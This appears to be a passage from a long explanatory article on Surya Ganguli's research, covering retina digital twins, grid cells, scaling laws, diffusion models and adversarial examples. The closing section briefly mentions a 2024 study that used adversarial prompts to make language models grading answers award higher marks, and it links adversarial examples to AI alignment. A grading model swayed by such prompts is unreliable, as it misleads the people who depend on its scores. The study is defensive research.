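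A flash lights the whole screen evenly, so every unit of one type receives the same input, and the 10,368 contributions reduce to eight, one for each type. Three of the types are important. An OFF type produces the small responses to the ordinary flashes, and two ON types, which respond to brightening, produce the burst. One ON type has a filter that peaks early and fades slowly, so it adds up several flashes and contributes more when they come quickly. The other has a filter that peaks late and fades fast, so its contribution depends only on the last flash. Rapid flashes therefore increase the early-peaking type's contribution, which makes the burst come earlier.

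The details of this mechanism changed between papers. In the 2023 analysis, two of the three types are OFF and one is ON, and an OFF type helps to drive the burst. The balance between two types still sets the timing, and a model with only three pathways reproduces the main features. The explanation of latency coding also changed. Tanaka and colleagues found fast OFF excitation cut short by slow ON inhibition, as an earlier theory had proposed. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found delayed inhibition within both the ON and the OFF pathways, and argued that this fits the physiology better. Ganguli told Weiler that "in every single case" the extracted circuit was the one earlier experiments had converged on, which overstates the agreement for these two responses.

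Experiments on real retinas have since pointed to a mechanism the network lacks. In *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024) traced the timing of the omitted-flash response to inhibitory synapses that weaken with repeated use. According to a review, *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, the burst no longer shifts with the flash rate when experimenters block glycine, which one group of amacrine cells uses as a chemical signal. The network's weights stay fixed while it runs, so its synapses can't weaken in this way, and its filters may only imitate the effect. The three pathways could still be part of the real circuit, but this case shows that a network can predict a response accurately while missing part of its cause.

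### The dispute over grid cells

The retina network was trained to match the measured firing of real cells. When modelers instead train a network on a task, they have to choose the target outputs themselves, and the argument over grid cells is largely about that choice.

Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. As an animal moves around, each grid cell fires at the points of a hexagonal lattice covering the floor. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires at one or a few seemingly random spots. Many neuroscientists think grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

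In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why grid cells fire in such a regular pattern. The longer version is *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023), and Ganguli is an author of both. The team simulated an animal wandering around a square box and gave its velocity to a recurrent network, which had to output the activity of simulated place cells. Many of the network's internal units came to fire in a lattice, although the team had not programmed one.

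When the simulated place cells had broad, simple firing fields, the units formed square lattices. When each place cell instead had a center-surround field, with excitation in the middle and inhibition around it, the patterns became irregular. They became hexagonal when the units were also restricted to nonnegative firing rates, like real neurons. These results held across three quite different network designs.

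The explanation uses the mathematics of pattern formation. Any lattice is a sum of waves, each a set of parallel ridges across the floor. A center-surround field has a characteristic size, so waves of one particular spacing represent it best, whatever their direction. Many mixtures of these waves work about equally well, which explains the irregular patterns. The ban on negative firing favors a mixture of three waves at 60 degrees to one another. These can line up so that their sum reaches +3 at the peaks but only −1.5 in the troughs, whereas the sum of two perpendicular waves ranges from −2 to +2. Cutting off negative values therefore distorts the three-wave pattern less, and its peaks form a hexagonal lattice.

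In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected that the lattice comes from the modeler's choices, not from path integration. (Fiete had earlier co-written one of the hand-designed models that Sorscher and colleagues wanted to improve on.) Schaeffer's team trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a box 2.2 meters wide. Most succeeded, with errors under 10 centimeters, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though a single lattice-like unit was enough for a network to count. No such units developed in networks trained to output either coordinates or place cells without a surround.

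Center-surround targets did not guarantee a lattice either. The target formula described in the papers by Sorscher and colleagues gave no grids; their code used a slightly different one. Schaeffer and colleagues then tested 1,086 networks across the range of settings where the theory predicts lattices. One exceeded the benchmark, but two others with the same settings and different random seeds did not. The width the modeler chose for the place cells also determined the lattice spacing. In real animals, grid cells come in several groups, or modules, each with a spacing about 1.4 times that of the next smaller one, but the trained networks almost always produced a single module.

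Sorscher and colleagues reply that grid cells should appear only under certain conditions. In their 2023 paper, they call nonnegative firing and center-surround outputs essential, so they expect the thousands of networks trained on coordinates or simple place cells to fail. They also report that their trained networks fit recordings of real neurons better than hand-designed models do. Their reply accounts for the number of failures, but not for the failures inside the predicted range or the missing modules. In a rejoinder, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues maintained that such networks almost never develop grids unless researchers build them in separately.

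The two groups' simulation results are more alike than their conclusions. One of the three designs that Sorscher and colleagues tested does no path integration and only converts place-cell signals into another code, yet it produces the same hexagons under the same conditions. In these models, path integration is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for grid cells. The theory explains why the lattice is hexagonal more convincingly than it explains why brains have such a lattice.

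Researchers still dispute whether the brain meets these conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that real place cells vary in size, often have several firing fields and show no inhibitory surround. Sorscher and colleagues interpret the surround as grid cells exciting the place cells whose fields are nearest the animal and inhibiting those with neighboring fields, an interpretation that experiments could test. More recent models produce several modules, but only by combining path integration with a different, nonlinear measure of how well the cells encode position.

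### Writing to the brain

Experimenters can also test a digital twin by using it to control the brain circuit it models. They first search for an input that produces the desired response in the twin, because the search takes far more trials than an animal could complete. Then they try that input on the brain. Ganguli cites a twin of V4, a visual area in primates. Researchers used it to find images predicted to make V4 neurons fire strongly, and the images did so in the real neurons.

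Stimulation can bypass the eyes. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues, including Ganguli, built simple decoders that infer what a mouse is looking at from activity in its visual cortex. They used the decoders to choose which neurons to stimulate, and stimulating about twenty was enough to make the mice behave as if they had seen a particular image. That behavior is the evidence for a percept, since mice can't report what they see. The decoders were also much simpler than a digital twin, so the experiment supports the idea of writing to the brain more than the use of twins to do it.

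A 2025 preprint by Jacob Hull, Ganguli and John Huguenard comes closer to the full method. It concerns absence seizures, which cause brief lapses of awareness. As Ganguli describes it, they built a twin of the epileptic brain, analyzed how it produced seizures, and derived signals that controlled the seizures' amplitude, first in the twin and then in animals. His summary gives no figures for the size of the effect, and changing a seizure's amplitude does not necessarily prevent the seizure.

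Control is a harder test than prediction because the model has to be right about the effects of an intervention. A model can pass this test and still be wrong about the mechanism. For example, a twin that represents a group of cells as one unit could be used to find a signal that works without identifying which cells are responsible.

### The sense of self

Ganguli has proposed using digital twins to study how people come to be aware of themselves. He starts from evidence in neurology that damage to particular circuits alters the sense of self in particular ways. During some epileptic seizures, a person can drink from a cup without being conscious of doing so. After damage to the cingulate cortex, some patients with chronic pain still feel the pain but no longer suffer from it.

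He then takes up a hypothesis from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. A complex animal's brain has one map of the outside world, from the senses, and another of the body's internal state, including its muscles, hormones and water level. To stay alive, the animal must keep its internal state within safe limits, so it needs to predict how outside events will affect that state. For example, nearby water can relieve its thirst, while a predator can kill it. Ganguli suggests that the sense of self is rooted in this predictive model and in the decisions it guides.

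To test the idea, he would build a twin of the whole brain with parts that correspond to its main regions. Researchers could damage one part at a time and see whether the twin's behavior changed as patients' behavior does after similar damage. A match would support the theory as an account of behavior, but it would not show that the twin was aware of anything. The theory also needs a criterion for how much prediction and control a self requires. A heating system that uses weather forecasts predicts how outside conditions will affect a building's temperature and acts to keep it within limits, but few people would say the system has a sense of self.

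No whole-brain model of this kind exists. Ganguli writes that "we are very far from achieving such a twin," and he thinks it may take years of work across neurobiology, psychiatry and control theory. The retina twin covers 26 ganglion cells from three salamander retinas, and researchers still do not know which cells set the timing of the retina's response to a missing flash.

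## 2022 to 2026: theories that predict how AI systems learn and fail

In August 2025 the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, launched a collaboration, directed by Ganguli, to look for the principles behind modern AI. It has 17 members, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the physicist Lenka Zdeborová, and can receive up to $2 million a year for four years, with a possible three-year extension. In *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation*, the Pehlevan Group, one member's laboratory, describes the plan as treating AI as a complex physical system.

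In his own recent work, Ganguli applies Feynman's standard of understanding to language models, image generators and image classifiers.

### How much data a language model needs

Companies use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs. Loss usually falls as a power of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase in data removes the same fraction of the loss that training can still remove. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), including Ganguli, showed that discarding training examples in the right order could in theory make the error fall exponentially, and their image classifiers beat the power law in practice. Finding the right order is difficult. According to *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), methods that rank examples by a score fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, so they can't beat the power law there.

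Pruning also does not explain the value of the power in the scaling law. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, including Ganguli, 2026) derives that value from two measurable properties of text.

The first is how quickly correlations fade with distance. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some pairs of tokens occur n places apart more often than chance would produce, and the strength of this correlation falls roughly as n^−β. A model has to detect the correlation in a limited sample. With P tokens of training data, random error in the estimate is about 1/√P, so the correlation stands out only if n^−β is larger than that. The longest useful distance is therefore

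n* ≈ P^(1/2β)

The second property is how much context helps. Uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader takes in more of the preceding text, but it approaches a floor that no amount of context can remove. The part above the floor falls roughly as n^−γ. If a model makes good use of all the context within its reach, replacing n with n* gives

excess loss ≈ P^(−γ/2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On TinyStories, halving the excess loss takes about 8.4 times as much usable context (2 to the power 1/0.325), which in turn requires about 42 times as much data.

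| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/2β | Exponent in trained models | Data needed to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173 to 0.185 | about 42 times |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 | about 136 times |

The fifth column uses the first eight points of each curve from transformers that the team trained from scratch on different amounts of text. With 12 points on TinyStories, the range drops to between 0.149 and 0.175, which only just reaches the prediction. The error bars for WikiText are also wide enough that halving the excess loss could take anywhere from about 65 to nearly 400 times the data.

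A stricter test is to compare the loss curves for each context length separately. These curves differ widely, but they fell onto a single curve when Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled them using β and γ. One exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best when β was about 0.65, well below the measured value. Its overall loss still fell at the predicted rate, and nobody has explained the mismatch.

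The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach, so the length of that context is what mainly limits its performance. The team tested contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the remaining errors fell faster than the overall loss, consistent with this assumption. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks.

Measuring γ required trained language models too, because there are far too many possible contexts to count directly. The prediction would be partly circular if γ depended on the type of model. But a method based on counting sequences gave a similar curve, as did Mamba, which is not a transformer.

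A competing theory comes from within the Simons collaboration, whose members include Maissam Barkeshli and Matthieu Wyart, one of Ganguli's co-authors on the scaling paper. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on random walks, sequences made by hopping at random between connected points in a graph with about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Each point depends only on the one before it, and correlations decay exponentially, so the data contain no power laws. The loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75 for the amount of training data.

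The two results can both be right. A random walk requires no long context, so extra data can only improve the model's estimates of which point follows which. Cagnetta and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which those estimates improve quickly and context is the limiting factor. A second experiment by Barkeshli and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Cagnetta's theory. They replaced real text with progressively simpler imitations, ending with sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5 throughout, although under the theory, removing the long-range correlations should have changed it.

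Some of the disagreement may come from how the teams fit their curves. Barkeshli and colleagues include the floor in their fits and warn that omitting it can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Cagnetta and colleagues fit straight lines to the logarithm of the loss itself, which treats the floor as negligible. If the true exponent on TinyStories were twice as large, halving the excess loss would take about 6.5 times the data instead of 42 times.

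It is also unclear whether the formula applies to commercial models. The GPT-2-style networks had 98 million to 600 million weights, and even with the largest training sets they could use only a few tens of tokens of context. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. The formula is not a limit for every learner, either. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that convolutional networks can do better than it predicts on artificial hierarchical data, and people, who learn from far fewer words than language models do, may be another exception.

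### Why diffusion models make new images

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little at a time. In theory, a perfect one would only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with the reason. Given a noisy image, the estimate with the smallest average error is a weighted average of all the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy one:

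weight ∝ exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the squared distance is 10 to one training image and 12 to another. The nearer image has 2.7 times the weight of the other when σ² is 1, and about 22,000 times the weight when σ² has fallen to 0.1. Each step also moves the picture toward the image with the most weight, which raises that weight further, until the picture is an exact copy of that image. A model can therefore make new images only if it doesn't fully achieve its training objective.

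Convolutional networks are restricted in two ways. They are local, meaning that the output at each pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. They also apply the same filters everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output, a property called translation symmetry. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under each restriction.

| Restriction | What the best denoiser produces |
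|---|---|
| None | Copies of training images |
| Translation symmetry | Copies, possibly shifted |
| Locality | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of training patches from any position |

In a finished mosaic, each pixel has the color at the center of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. In the simplest example, the model trains on two images, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The denoiser can produce any image in which every pixel matches the majority of the patch around it. For example, it can produce stripes two pixels wide but not one pixel wide. The number of possible images grows exponentially with image size.

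Real networks usually surround the image with a border of zeros, which shows where the edges are, so Kamb and Ganguli added this to the theory. They also measured how large a patch the trained networks used. It was large early in the process, when the network lays out the picture, and under about five pixels wide near the end. Patch size is the only quantity they fitted to the networks instead of deriving.

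They then gave the theory and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. Across four collections of small images (digits, clothes, faces and the mixed photographs of CIFAR-10), the theory typically accounted for 89% to 96% of the variation in the networks' output. It also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three sleeves. These mistakes occur because parts of the image more than a few pixels apart develop independently in the final steps, so the process doesn't control the total number of legs or sleeves.

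The match weakens for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect one another. On CIFAR-10, the theory accounted for 77% of the variation in one such network's output, compared with 48% for the theory of pure copying. Kamb and Ganguli observed that attention often seemed to form a coherent object from the predicted mosaic, but they have no theory of how it does so.

An independent test was less favorable. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, rebuilt the model and compared it with another network with attention. The model scored 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match. A Wiener filter, a classical linear method that uses only the average image and the correlations between pixels, scored 0.72, and a second diffusion network scored 0.93. Since such a simple filter does so well, much of the score must reflect the broad layout of light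 and color, so a high score doesn't show that a theory explains how objects form.

Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the data. Nearby pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so even the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional design, relies mostly on nearby pixels. This helps fill a gap in Kamb and Ganguli's account. Their ResNet could draw on at most a 17 × 17 patch of a 32 × 32 image, but their U-Net could use the whole image, and nothing in its design made it stay local.

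The training data can't fully explain what a diffusion model generates either. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version, which shrinks the image in three stages, made new, fairly realistic faces. A version with four stages mostly copied its training images, and one with two produced distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels blurred the results without changing the patch size, so locality alone doesn't explain realistic images.

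Training time also matters for networks that are able to copy their training images. Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that large models avoid copying mainly because engineers stop training them early enough. The time before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training images, so with a large collection it may exceed any practical training run. They think the question of why models avoid copying is largely settled, and that theorists should now ask what a model learns before it starts to copy. The patch theory gives an unusually exact answer for small convolutional networks, but nobody has an equally exact answer for the many commercial image generators that use attention.

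### Why networks are easily fooled

Researchers have known for more than a decade about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, an attacker may change each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255, a change people can hardly see. An ordinary network that correctly classifies about 95% of unaltered photographs can misclassify every photograph altered in this way.

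In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the full set of images that a network assigns to a concept. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images that it rates at least 90% likely to be a cat. To sample this set, they started from random static and repeatedly adjusted the pixels until the "cat" probability reached 90%. With an ordinary network, the result still looks like static to a person.

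They then estimated how many dimensions these samples fill. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Their main measure, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which samples vary substantially:

dimension = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

If samples vary equally in three directions, the dimension is 3, but if the variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is about 1.5. For an ordinary network, each perceptual manifold had a dimension of about 3,060, while natural photographs of the same class had a dimension of about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighboring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the figures were more than 130,000 for a network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that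 matches images with captions, showed the same pattern, and its manifold for a string of gibberish was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

Volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment. It suggests why attacks succeed, because if the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, some part of it is close to any picture of a dog. In a simplified model, they treat the set as a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. The squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes a term equal to (D − d)/6. With D at 3,072, this term is about 509 when d is 20 and 2 when d is 3,060.

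The simplified model explains the direction of the effect better than its size. An attack within the standard limit can cover a squared distance of only about 3, but even ellipsoids that fill every dimension are at an average squared distance of about 50. In real networks, however, the measured distance fell toward zero as the dimension rose.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 networks from a public ranking of resistance to attack. The more resistant networks had manifolds with fewer dimensions, and those manifolds lay farther from random images, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce dimension. The pattern also held on ImageNet. Even in the most resistant networks, the manifolds averaged about 250 dimensions, about 25 times the figure for photographs. The samples began to look like real animals only for the few classes with the lowest dimensions. In one network that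 withstood attacks on 71% of images, people could recognize the samples for horse, dog and deer, whose manifolds had 140, 133 and 80 dimensions.

Other researchers have blamed features that predict the class but that people don't notice. Salvatore and colleagues reply that ignoring a few features would not explain why resistant networks shrink the entire manifold. The two accounts may overlap, because a network that stopped relying on faint patterns across the whole image might also accept fewer kinds of static.

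They also call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. More than ten years of research has not made classifiers behave well over an exponentially large space of images. They think aligning a powerful system may be even harder, because it requires good behavior over an exponentially large space of images and text.

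The comparison with people is indirect, because it uses natural photographs as a stand-in for human perception, which nobody measured. A dimension of 10 to 20 is probably too low for people, who also recognize cats in sketches, cartoons and badly damaged prints, so the set of images they accept is larger than the set of photographs. In one sense that set has all 3,072 dimensions, since a faint speckle in any direction leaves a cat recognizable, but the participation ratio gives very little weight to such small variations. The mismatch is still real, because no person would confidently see a cat in static.

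The sampling method also links the two quantities in the test, distance and dimension. If a network's "cat" set lies close to random static, the search stops after a small adjustment and the sample is still mostly static, which varies in every direction. A short distance therefore produces a high dimension almost automatically. The evidence across networks is also only correlational. Engineers usually make networks resistant by training them on adversarial examples, which could lower the dimension as a side effect. A stronger test would be to train networks specifically to shrink their perceptual manifolds and check whether attacks became harder.

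These experiments did not measure any system's values or intentions, so their lesson for alignment is drawn by analogy. The lesson is most convincing when someone is searching for inputs that cause failure. In 2024, Ganguli and Atsushi Yamamura did this with text, using adversarial prompts to get better marks from language models that were grading answers. The lesson applies less to ordinary use, because people rarely give a system anything like the random noise that makes up most possible inputs.
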